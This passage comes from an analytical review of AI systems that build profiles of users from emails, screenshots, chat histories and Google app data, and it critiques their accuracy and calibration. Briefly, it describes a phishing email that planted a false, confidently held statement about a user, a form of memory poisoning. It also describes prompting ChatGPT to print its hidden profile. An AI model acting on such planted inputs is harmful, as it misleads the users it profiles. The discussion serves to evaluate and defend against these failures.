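| Recover a fact by combining messages and calendar | 58–75% | 86% | 59% |
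| Tell a current situation from an outdated one | 39–51% | 73% | 31% |
| Infer a higher-level pattern, such as a motive | 47–59% | 75% | 32% |
| Respond safely when a request conflicts with the person's constraints | 36–55% | 64% | 5% |

Brown and colleagues checked that GPT-5.4 could recover each fact from the relevant fragments alone, and they discarded fragments that gave the fact away or did not support it. In the test, a model must cite evidence from the logs, and another model grades its answer against a key. Three human annotators agreed with the grades in over 95% of 300 sampled cases. These checks make the questions fair, but the scores for facts and patterns cover only what the evidence supports. As in the Reddit test by Staab and colleagues, they don't measure how often a model would report a routine that the person doesn't have.

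Inconsistency can't fully explain the low figures for three correct runs, although the researchers attribute them to it. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 55% on higher-level patterns but earned full credit in all three runs on only 3% of them. If every answer were either right or wrong and the runs were independent, a model averaging 55% would earn full credit in all three runs on at least 16% of the patterns (0.55³). Many answers must therefore have been partly right. The error analysis supports this, since 65% of the imperfect answers about patterns left out a fact the answer key required, and 29% mentioned relevant evidence but missed the conclusion.

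The pattern questions are also a weaker test than they appear, because they are about what routines mean rather than the routines themselves. One question is which professional identity connects a man's teaching, grant and contract papers, and the expected answer is that he is an educator and a leader, which no later calendar entry could clearly refute.

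## A running model of the user built from email and screenshots

The General User Model is the system that inferred frequent travel from emails about airline bonuses. Shaikh and colleagues designed it to keep a list of plain-language statements about one person and to update the list whenever that person does something on a computer. It accepts almost any record that a model can process. When the first author gave it step counts and weight-training logs, it inferred with a confidence of 0.6 that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise.

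Shaikh and colleagues asked the people themselves whether the model's statements about them were true, because no one could tell from later logs whether, for example, a deadline mattered more to someone than exercise.

### From an observation to a statement

In the paper's main example, the first author, who likes ice cream, is writing a paper in Overleaf, an online editor, and keeps switching to a YouTube video of an ice cream recipe.

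The program takes screenshots when the person types or clicks. Qwen 2.5 VL, an open-weight model that can read images, transcribes the screen and describes what the person did across up to ten images. The later stages work from this text, so its mistakes carry over to them. In their later study of phone use, Shaikh and colleagues tested a similar step on three ten-minute recordings of computer use. Two of the researchers also described the recordings by hand, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the automatic descriptions matched theirs. Descriptions made from images alone scored 0.60 at best, and adding a log of keystrokes and mouse movements raised this to 0.70.

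The next step is a privacy audit. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model used for the rest of the system, looks up what is already stored about how the person shares information. It then answers five questions, including what kind of data this is, who would receive it and whether it should be passed on. For a professor who often discusses course materials by email but has never shared financial details with colleagues, the audit should let a work email through and block a banking password.

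If the observation passes, the model writes down its reasoning, in this example that the user seems distracted because they type only now and then between looks at the video. From this it produces the statement "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." It then gives the statement two scores from 1 to 10, a 6 for its confidence and a 4 for decay, which is how quickly the statement will go out of date.

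The prompt defines the confidence rating as a support score, which measures how much evidence there is for the statement. It instructs the model to score conservatively, because the user may have only glanced at an application on the screen, and to reserve scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence.

The decay score matters when the system searches its list. It first finds statements that share words with the new one, with rare words counting for more, and then multiplies each statement's relevance by

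exp(−2αt)

where t is the statement's age in days and α is its decay score, scaled to between 0 and 1. With a score of 4 (α = 0.4), a statement keeps 45% of its weight after a day and 0.4% after a week. Even with the lowest score of 1, it keeps only 25% after a week and 0.2% after a month. Unless new observations renew it or an application switches the decay off, a lasting fact about someone soon drops far down the search results. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the scale. In another passage, being a Ph.D. student has a factor of 1.0 and supposedly decays slowly, but by the formula it would lose 86% of its weight in a day.

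The search also ranks statements lower if they closely resemble ones it has already picked, to avoid near-duplicates. The language model then classifies each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new statement. It rewrites any related statements together with the new one and assigns new confidence and decay scores.

### How two sixes become a ten

The second observation in the example, also with a confidence of 6, is that the user messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merges the two observations into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

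Some increase would be reasonable. Suppose each observation alone would justify a 60% probability that the person has this habit, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the observations are independent, the combined odds are

O₁ × O₂ / O₀

where O₀ is the odds before either observation. The division is necessary because O₁ and O₂ both already include the base rate. If one person in ten has the habit, O₀ is 1/9 and the combined probability is 95%. If half of all people have it, the result is only 69%. Two moderately convincing observations can therefore justify high confidence in an unusual habit.

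But neither 6 was a rating of this habit. One was for viewing recipes while writing, and the other was for sending messages in a single meeting. The colleague may have asked for the recipes, or both events may have had the same cause, such as a party that weekend. The system also doesn't count the hours of writing when the user didn't look at ice cream. In the earlier coffee example, counting the days without an order lowered the probability of a habit from 44% to 1%. The prompt also requires explicit, direct evidence for a 10, and two events can't provide that for the word "regularly".

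The first author confirms that ice cream recipes are their favourite distraction from writing, so the statement is true. But someone without the habit could leave the same two traces, so a score of 10 was too high. The paper's appendix also shows the first statement, based on the same screenshots, with a score of 10 instead of 6. If both scores are real outputs, the model can score the same evidence very differently.

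Revision can also lower confidence scores when statements contradict each other. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays on the list, but searches skip it by default.

### The email test

The 18 people in the email test took their 200 messages from Gmail's primary inbox, which excludes promotions and messages from social networks. Their median age was 26, most came from an academic institution, and all but one had a degree. Each person judged 30 statements about themselves as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. One reduced version only wrote new statements and gave no confidence scores. The other revised its statements but had no search, so it had access to only the most recent ones.

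The table also includes the later screenshot study. The "constant guess" column gives the Brier score that would result if the confidence in every statement were set to the share of statements that were true.

| Version | Judged true | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, new statements only | 74.4% ± 7.8 | no scores | 0.19 | 42% |
| Email, revision without search | 73.3% ± 4.4 | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.20 | 46% |
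| Email, full system | 76.2% ± 5.9 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.18 | 62% |
| Screenshots, full system | 79% ± 7 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.17 | not tested |

The last column shows how often participants preferred each version's statements in head-to-head comparisons. They clearly preferred the full system's statements, although these were true only slightly more often than the other versions' statements.

Hedged statements, like obvious ones, are easier to get right. The system called one participant "likely a frequent traveler", which even someone who rarely flies could accept as a fair reading of their inbox. It is also unclear what a confidence of 0.9 means for a statement that already contains "likely".

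In a questionnaire, participants also rated accuracy at 6.47 out of 7 on average. But the question covered only high-confidence statements and asked how accurate they were with respect to the emails, so a statement could be rated highly and still be wrong about the person.

### Comparing the confidence scores with a constant guess

Shaikh and colleagues call the full system well calibrated, but its Brier score was hardly better than a constant guess would get. The margin of error runs from 0.14 to 0.20, so the confidence scores could be moderately useful or slightly worse than having none.

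The paper compares the 0.17 with the 0.36 of the version without search, which is a very weak baseline. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and complete certainty would have scored 0.27. Overconfidence alone can't explain a score of 0.36, so that version must have given low confidence to many true statements. Search clearly fixed a serious problem with revision, but this doesn't show that the repaired scores are good. The version that never revised its statements gave no scores, so the test doesn't show how good the model's first ratings are either.

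A Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + miscalibration − sorting

Here p is the share of true statements, so the first part is the score of a constant guess. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of statements at that confidence level that are true. Sorting measures how much that share varies between levels. In the email test, sorting was only about 0.01 larger than miscalibration.

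The scores could still contain useful information despite this small difference. Most were too low, and if the typical error was 15 points, miscalibration would be about 0.02 and sorting about 0.03, and correcting the scores would lower the Brier score to about 0.15.

Participants judged every statement with a confidence of 10 to be true, which is the best evidence that the scores are related to accuracy. The researchers drew each person's statements from across the confidence range. If they did so evenly, about 18 of the full system's 180 statements had a score of 10. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy and 76% of statements were true, the chance that all 18 were true would be less than 1%. But 18 out of 18 is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%, so it doesn't show that a score of 10 can be trusted completely.

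The 76% accuracy is also hard to generalize because the sample was deliberately drawn from across the confidence range. The list a user would typically see is probably more accurate than the sample if most of its statements have high scores, and less accurate if most have low scores.

The prompt probably explains much of the underconfidence. It instructs the model to score how much evidence the record contains for a statement, while the participants judged whether the statement was true. An inbox may contain little evidence that its owner knows investments can lose money, even though the owner almost certainly does. The model would then be following the prompt correctly by giving a low score, but that score would underestimate the probability that the statement is true.

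Shaikh and colleagues reply that underconfidence is the better error for such a system, because an overconfident one might wrongly assume that it knows what someone prefers. They expect that better prompts or further training would improve the scores. The first point is reasonable, but underconfidence also has a cost when software acts on the numbers. Gumbo, an assistant they built on the user model, estimates the probability P that a suggestion will be useful. It interrupts the user only if the expected benefit is high enough, which by the paper's equations means

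P > F / (B + F + M)

where B is the benefit of a useful suggestion, F the cost of an unwanted interruption and M the cost of failing to offer help. If an unwanted interruption costs twice as much as each of the others, the threshold is 50%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of being useful would pass, but not if the assistant put that chance at 45%.

### Five people and their screens

In the second study, five people used Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It only observed on the first day, then made suggestions on the other four. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, partly because few people would let a stranger's program record their screen. The university's ethics board capped the study at five people. Shaikh and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly to technical users who are familiar with AI.

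Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements true. The researchers again describe the system as calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.28 does not support this. Lower scores are better, and the system would have scored better by giving every statement the same confidence, whether 0.79 (a score of 0.17), 1 (0.21) or 0.5 (0.25).

Sorting can't be negative, so by the three-part formula miscalibration was at least 0.28 − 0.17 = 0.11. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 34 percentage points between the stated confidence and the share of true statements, or 27 points at the favourable end of the margin of error. As in the email test, the researchers attribute the error to underconfidence. Assigning 45% confidence to every statement would produce the same Brier score.

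The confidence scores may have been lower here because the prompt warned that an application on the screen proves little, a warning that applies to nearly every screenshot but to few emails. The scores may still have ranked the statements usefully. Participants noticed that plain facts, such as where someone works, tended to have higher confidence than judgements about the person. One participant was unimpressed by the facts: "What's so special about this? It's just me."

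The judgements were more surprising, and participants accepted many of them. One participant confirmed being unhappy with their job, and another confirmed struggling to fix bugs in a research project. The suggestions based on such statements were sometimes very good. One participant received a plan for their move that accounted for their roommate, budget and move-in date, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out.

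### A phishing email and a partial view of a life

One participant in the email test found a statement about their interests that came from a phishing email. They said the statement was not accurate at all but had "decently high" confidence.

The published accuracy may not include this error. The researchers asked participants to skip any statement that violated their privacy, and participants skipped 7 of the full system's 180. The participant who reported the phishing email had skipped three statements and mentioned the email when explaining why. If all seven skipped statements were false, accuracy would fall from 76% to about 73%. If each also had a confidence of 0.8, the Brier score would rise from 0.17 to 0.19. These changes are small, but leaving out confident errors matters more for judging whether the system's confidence can be trusted.

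The exported emails showed whether the owner had read or answered each message, so the system had some information about which ones mattered to the owner. An unanswered message is evidence of what the sender wanted from the owner, but only weak evidence of the owner's interests. Revision could make the problem worse, because several similar scam emails would produce several similar statements, and the model might treat them as confirming one another, as it did with the two ice cream observations.

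Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could send messages designed to change what the system infers about a user. They suggest filtering out such messages, or asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. Neither would remove the risk entirely. For example, a scam that fits the user's profile wouldn't seem out of character, so the system wouldn't ask about it.

Even genuine emails can give a misleading picture of a person. For some participants, the system focused too much on their finances, one hobby or a recent purchase. One said the emails in that account weren't representative of their life. Screenshots cover more, but participants in the second study still regretted that the system couldn't see what they did on their phones. The system occasionally invented applications that weren't on the user's computer, or linked unrelated statements. The researchers acknowledge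 that it still makes a few errors with high confidence.

### Successors in 2026

Several later systems build on this work, including one for chat histories covered in the next section. The closest thing to a replication is *Behavior Latticing* (2026), in which Zhao, Yang and colleagues recorded the screens of nine people for at least four days. The participants rated statements from the General User Model alongside "insights" from a new system that looks for motives. For example, the General User Model wrote that one participant used a timer website as part of a work routine. The new system wrote that the same person's productivity tools showed an intention to work but didn't always lead to work.

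Participants rated the older system's statements at an average of 1.72 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". This supports the earlier finding that people mostly accept what the system writes about them. But they gave the statements an average of only −0.37 for revealing something important about who they were. The insights scored higher on this question, at 1.17, but lower for accuracy, at 1.30.

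The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with 174 ratings in total, the result is compatible with both no loss of accuracy and a loss of almost 0.9 points. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that their system gains depth without sacrificing accuracy is therefore too strong. The system made some of its errors by reading too much into ordinary behaviour. In one insight, it treated the time a participant spent cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from research. Another participant thought several insights were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

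*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) went further and inferred long-term goals from a week of screenshots. Its system, Tempo, uses Gemini 3 Flash to group actions into activities and activities into goals. For example, it inferred that one participant wanted to build a professional identity through independent game development. The 14 participants rated 80% of the full system's goals at least 1 for accuracy on the same −3 to 3 scale. The figure was 79% for a version without an initial description of the user, and also 79% for one that lacked both this description and the intermediate levels. As in the email test, large changes to the system barely affected how many of its statements people accepted.

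Participants rated 87% of the goals as reflecting their priorities when Tempo had the description they wrote before the recording began, compared with 73% without it. But when Tempo gave the description too much weight, it made confident errors. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

Sapkota and colleagues also give reasons to treat the 80% with caution. Several participants accepted flattering or validating goals without checking the evidence. The researchers compare this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see a vague description as uniquely true of themselves. Some participants also behaved differently because they knew the system was monitoring them. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so even an accurate summary of that week might not describe an ordinary week.

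Neither study tested whether higher confidence went with higher accuracy, although Tempo produces confidence scores. Both teams included researchers from the original project, so their results are not independent replications.

Newer assistants already rely on the General User Model. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) use it to build the long-term memory of Coco, an assistant that watches the desktop and offers help. They note that users never confirm the statements the General User Model produces. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's F1 score for offering help at the right moments rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The score falls when Coco interrupts unnecessarily or misses a moment when the user wanted help. Coco learned mainly from which suggestions users accepted or dismissed and when they asked for help, so the higher score shows that its timing improved but not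 that it stored accurate statements about them.

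## What chat assistants conclude from conversation histories

People often tell an assistant things about themselves, such as that they are vegetarian or are flying to Singapore in July. Browsing logs rarely contain such statements. When a system stores one, even in paraphrase, Monteiro and colleagues call it a memory, to distinguish it from an inference. For example, a system might store the memory that someone works as a software engineer at Google. A model could then infer that the person probably earns $180,000 to $250,000, because large technology companies usually pay about that much.

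A stored fact is wrong if the user wasn't serious, was talking about someone else or has changed since. An inference can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right. For example, an assistant might infer that an engineer earns a high salary when the engineer works part-time or in a country with lower salaries. Assistants' user profiles usually mix facts and inferences without marking which is which.

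### From saved notes to automatic profiles

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes that users could read and delete. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a later version, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that summarizes what past conversations reveal about the user. ChatGPT receives this summary at the start of every new chat. Users couldn't open it at first, but some got ChatGPT to print it.

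*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes the profile ChatGPT built of the software developer Simon Willison from past conversations. It covers programming, the energy use of AI, cooking and Willison's home in Half Moon Bay, California. It also calls Willison "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", citing conversations about pelican migration and local wildlife, but also pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. Willison didn't dispute this entry, except to protest "I have other interests though!", and thought the model had chosen quite well what to keep. Some details were plainly wrong, such as a statistic that Willison had been active on two days in the last one day.

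The profile also affected ChatGPT's responses to unrelated requests. When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, it added a large Half Moon Bay sign.

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a more capable version of the background process, which it calls dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the new profile as continuous prose in categories such as work, hobbies and travel, and says users can read and correct it. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Its score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and for staying up to date from 52.2% to 75.1%.

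These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what people have told it, not whether its conclusions about them are true. Even keeping a profile up to date involves inference. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should be over. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update is false even though the original note was true. Models may also fail to revise their conclusions. In a small simulation in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), leading models started with three facts and reached over 120 inferred attributes in eight rounds of conversation. They retracted none of the attributes that later messages contradicted.

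### What "Confidence=high" tells a reader

In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a similar profile in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. It had 15 entries on how ChatGPT should respond, 8 on past topics and 14 "insights" about the user. These entries had confidence labels, and the only value Rehberger reports is "Confidence=high".

The entry "User's name is Johann" had this label, and so did one that described Rehberger's requests for step-by-step tests as a sign of "an analytical and structured problem-solving approach". The name is a stored fact that is easy to check, while the second entry is an inference about character. A security researcher would probably make such requests at work whatever their character. Both entries had the same label, so the label can't help a reader judge which is more likely to be true.

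OpenAI has not explained how it produces the labels. *How ChatGPT Memory Works* (2025), an outsider's attempt to reconstruct the system, guesses that they indicate how many messages went into a summary. If so, they would measure the amount of evidence, as the General User Model's scores do, and Willison's pelican jokes would have raised the confidence in the birdwatching entry as much as reports of real birds. Alternatively, the process may discard entries with lower confidence, so that "high" only means an entry was good enough to keep. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

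The printed confidence labels may not match what OpenAI stores. Both profiles come from asking ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions, and a model can invent text when it does this. One of Rehberger's printouts mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. The labels are probably real, because Rehberger checked the findings on two accounts, but the entries Willison quotes have no labels. OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version doesn't mention confidence labels either.

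Users can also ask ChatGPT directly how confident it is. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) had 15 Japanese users do this with GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The model had to describe each user under 18 headings, from name to values, separating what the user had stated from what it had inferred and rating its confidence in each inference from 1 to 6. The users then rated the stated facts and the inferences from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct).

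The users gave 72% of the inferences from the model's reasoning version a 5 or 6. Their ratings correlated with the model's confidence at 0.41. By the earlier formula, this means that in roughly 64% of pairs, the inference with the higher confidence also got the higher rating. That makes the confidence more useful than a label that never varies. However, the model printed its confidence next to each inference, so the users may have been more likely to agree with the confident ones.

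The model gave no answer on place of origin for seven of the 15 users or on gender for six, but it always gave one on personality and values, which are much harder to check. Across the headings, how often it gave no answer was unrelated to how highly users rated the answers it gave. Its "facts" were also sometimes wrong. It listed ten users as having stated their names, but only six of them rated the name 5 or 6. The other names may have come from the account or from a pasted document.

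### What 2,050 saved entries contain

Most of the evidence on what ChatGPT keeps concerns the older saved notes, not the automatic profiles. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 people, mostly from the United States and Europe, requested their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained saved notes, 2,050 in total.

The researchers searched the message before each entry for requests such as "remember", "save" or "forget". They found one for only 84 entries, so ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request. The search could have missed some requests if it covered only English words, because nearly half of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found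 no request for over 95% of entries. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* puts the share at 99.4% of 12,112 entries from 766 users. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of notes that relied on strong cues, unless ChatGPT treated many ordinary remarks as cues.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the 2,050 entries as containing psychological information. Some are intimate, such as a note that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. But the definition covers any emotion, desire, intention, perception, belief or piece of knowledge, so even a user's joke that their hair looked like a basket of bananas counted. Desires, which include ordinary preferences, appear in 73% of the psychological entries, and emotions in only 14%. In the larger collection, Garimella found that about 65% of entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a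 project or a fact about how the user works. Many psychological entries are probably no more sensitive than that, so the 52% does not mean that half the entries describe someone's character.

### How the researchers judged grounding

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the comparison text, not the share of entries that passed a test, and it depends heavily on how much text the researchers included. GPT-4o separately rated how well the text supported each entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

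| Text compared with the entry | Average share of words found | Average support rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% | 3.4 |
| Plus the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Plus entries already saved from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Plus entries saved from earlier conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The last two rows add text that ChatGPT wrote. On average, the user's own messages in the conversation contain only 63% of an entry's words. The rise to 84% comes from matches with earlier entries, which can show that ChatGPT is repeating itself but not that the user said anything similar.

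A user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the entry's three words appears in the request. If ChatGPT had already saved "User likes cooking," the word overlap would rise to 100% because that entry contains "user" and "likes," even though it adds no evidence about the user's taste in music.

The support ratings are more informative, and they changed little when the researchers added earlier entries. With all the text included, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 ratings for each kind of comparison text and agreed with about 94%. Some "unsupported" entries may have had good support in files that users uploaded, which GPT-4o could not see. For example, ChatGPT saved the name of a user who had asked for a cover letter and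 attached a file.

### Faithful to the conversation, false of the person

As with AutoProfiler's claims about Reddit users, these ratings show only whether the text supports an entry. None of the 80 users in the study were asked whether their entries were true. According to Rehberger's profile, Rehberger had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember facts, often fictional ones, to test its memory. A note that recorded a fictional fact word for word would earn the top rating even though it was false.

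The same can happen when someone writes fiction, plays a role or asks on behalf of a friend. An entry can also become false with time. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's saved notes tend to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. The note "User has insomnia" may never have been true, even if the user had trouble sleeping that week. A judge that accepts a summary as a fair paraphrase would consider either description well supported.

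Models can also draw false conclusions from real conversations. Zaman and Garimella gave Llama 3.3 70B the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which users had openly identified themselves, and compared its inferences with the users' own answers. The model misidentified half of the women as men. The published scores imply that it identified gender correctly about 77% of the time. Always answering "man" would have been right 66% of the time, based on Zaman and Hoque's breakdown of the same group.

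It also failed to identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and misjudged the country of about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians. It often classified them as American or British because it associated fluent English with America and technical skill with the West. Reading more of a history barely improved its guesses about gender and country, since most of the information it used was already in the first 5%.

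### 215 inferences from people's own histories

Monteiro and colleagues asked users about inferences drawn from their own conversations. In May 2026 they described the Reflective Layer, a tool that applies the method of the General User Model to an exported ChatGPT history. GPT-4.1 Mini extracts facts from the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 derives inferences from those facts, each with a confidence score and a sensitivity score. The tool links every inference to the messages it is based on.

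Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, tried the tool. It produced 9,973 facts and 7,395 inferences from 3,746 of their messages, or about two inferences per message. The participants rated 215 of these on a five-point scale for accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities.

Participants rated 166 inferences (77.2%) as accurate, meaning a 4 or 5, another 7.0% as neutral, and the remaining 34 as inaccurate. The accuracy rate is close to the 76% and 79% of statements that participants accepted in the email and screenshot studies. Participants didn't think 23 (13.9%) of the 166 accurate inferences were worth knowing. One accepted an inference about her planning habits but couldn't see why the system would want to know it.

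Accurate inferences made people uncomfortable much less often than inaccurate ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 accurate inferences, some of which concerned gender identity or unpublished research. Another 22 of the 215 total inferences (10.2%) were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, which is about two thirds of the inaccurate ones if the researchers used the same cut-off for both scales. Still, participants reported far more interest than distress overall, and one compared the tool to a journal.

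### How the selection affects the figures

The 215 inferences are only 3% of those the tool generated, and they are not a random sample. The tool sorts inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each participant chose one from each category that stood out to them. The tool then added the one with the highest sensitivity score among those the participant hadn't chosen. (One person had only a single inference about relationships, so the total is 215 instead of 216.)

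Participants may have chosen inferences because they were strikingly right or because they were absurd, so their choices could have raised or lowered the measured accuracy. The tool chose inferences that the model had scored as private, unexpected or potentially harmful, which probably raised the share of uncomfortable ones. The tool's choices may also have been less accurate, because an unexpected claim often goes further beyond the evidence.

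The published figures combine ratings of the inferences participants chose with ratings of those the tool chose. If participants rated 90% of their own choices as accurate, for example, they would have rated only about 64% of the tool's choices as accurate. The remaining 7,180 inferences have no ratings. Participants had about 15 minutes to look through an average of 411 inferences, roughly two seconds each, so they probably never read most of them. The 77.2% is therefore a poor estimate of the whole profile's accuracy.

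The researchers kept the confidence scores for all 215 inferences but don't report whether the more confident ones were more accurate. That comparison would have been useful because the earlier studies of the General User Model used a much weaker language model.

### A job advertisement, a stranger's name and a single request

One participant pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. It gave another participant someone else's name because of unrelated content. It treated a third participant's single request as a continuing pattern of behaviour. Others found class assignments listed as lasting research interests, or inferences drawn from messages someone else had written on a shared account. One had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business" and found acting listed as an interest.

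In most of these cases, the tool mistook text in the chat history for a description of the user. People often paste text into a chat to get help with it, and that text may have been written for or about someone else. Sometimes the user's request is the only clue to this. To save time and money, the tool read at most four of a user's messages per conversation, from the beginning and the end, and cut each message to 4,000 characters. If someone pasted a long advertisement and typed their request underneath, the cut could have removed the request. Commercial assistants may process conversations differently, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often ChatGPT makes such errors.

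### What users wanted done about errors

The participant whose single request the system had treated as a pattern wanted to be able to tell it, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." She also objected that it could turn one remark into "a large core memory". Others wanted wrong inferences removed and inferences tied to one task to expire when the task was over. Some were content for the system to keep accurate but private inferences as long as nobody else could use them. On average, participants rated their comfort with OpenAI using the inferences to improve conversations at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf.

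Monteiro and colleagues propose that a system show each new inference with the messages behind it and let the user accept or reject it before the system relies on it. Users could then catch a mistaken inference from a pasted advertisement early. The drawback is the effort, since few people would want to review two inferences for every message they send. The researchers leave open how to balance this effort against users' control.

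ChatGPT now offers some of these controls. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct the summary, see some of the sources behind a personalized answer and mark a source as not relevant. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but does not delete the original source. The summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". If it omits a false inference, users can't correct that inference there and might learn of it only when it affects an answer.

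## Whose behaviour a record shows: Google's assistant reading mail, photos and purchases

If a user pastes a job advertisement into a chat, an assistant may treat its details as facts about the user. This error is called misattribution, which means assigning something in a record to a person when it belongs to someone else or doesn't reflect them. Mail, photos and purchases carry the same risk on a larger scale, because people buy presents, photograph their children and let relatives use their accounts. Google has described the problem in some detail for its assistant, Gemini.

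In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's other Google apps. It began as a test version for paying subscribers in the United States. Users choose which apps to connect, and every connection is off by default (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

### What Gemini reads and how it selects

According to Google's help page, Gemini can use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, photos, videos, YouTube history, and saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping. Before connecting Google Photos, users must mark which face is theirs and let Google estimate missing locations. Google also promises insights about users' relationships and the people in their world, so Gemini has to work out who those people are.

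These records are far too large for a single prompt. Gemini 3, the model at launch, has a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper on the feature (Venkatachary, 2026). A user's emails and photos often exceed that many times over, so Gemini selects parts of the record for each answer, which Google calls context packing. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip, Gemini looks for the hotel booking in recent emails and for the user's tastes in past restaurant reservations.

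Some of the errors may occur because the search relies partly on similarity of meaning. Given a question about concerts, it could find a receipt for heavy metal tickets but miss an email about a brother's birthday that would explain the purchase, because the email isn't close in meaning to the question.

In March, Google made the feature more widely available in the United States, including to free users, and brought it to Gemini in the Chrome browser (Google, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). It announced the feature for Malaysia in April (Google, 2026). Personalized image generation became free for eligible American users in June (Abdullahi, *Google Brings Free Personalized Gemini AI Images to Millions of Users*, 2026). The feature reached the voice assistant Gemini Live in August (HelenTech, *Google、Gemini Live に Spark 連携や Gmail 管理機能を追加*, 2026) and Android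 Auto, Google's system for cars, in October (Priyadarshini, *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel*, 2026).

The March announcement gives no figures on whether the faults Google listed in January had become less common. In one of its examples, Gemini recommends a bag to match the user's new shoes. The recommendation makes sense only if the user bought the shoes for themselves and kept them.

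### Five kinds of misattribution

Google's paper lists known faults and gives an example of each, but no error rates. The table sorts the relevant faults by what the model gets wrong. The golf example comes from Woodward's launch post. The assumptions and the evidence that would expose each error are an interpretation of Google's examples.

| What is wrong | Google's example | Assumption that links record to person | Evidence that would expose the error |
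|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Concert tickets bought for a brother; a shared household account | Account holders buy, watch and search for themselves | A gift message, the name on the ticket, separate viewing histories |
| Motive | Hundreds of photos of a parent at a golf course, there for their son | People spend time at places because they like what happens there | Who is playing in the photos; whether the parent ever goes alone |
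| Completion | A book returned the next day; a cancelled reservation | A confirmation means that the purchase or visit went ahead | A refund or cancellation email |
| Time | An anniversary dinner suggested for a former partner | What old records show is still true | A new address, recent messages about the separation |
| Relation | A sibling labelled as a friend; a mother taken for a grandmother | The way people write to or appear with each other shows how they are related | A direct statement, or mentions of shared parents |

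The returned book should be the easiest error to fix, because the refund email usually arrives in the same inbox as the receipt. A system could look for a refund or cancellation before it treats a receipt as a completed purchase. The error about the brother's tickets is harder to fix, because there may be no record that they were a present if the user hands them over at dinner.

A summary can also drop the words that would have prevented the error. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI memory systems, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" shortened to "allergic to peanuts". Similarly, "concert tickets for my brother" could become "concert tickets".

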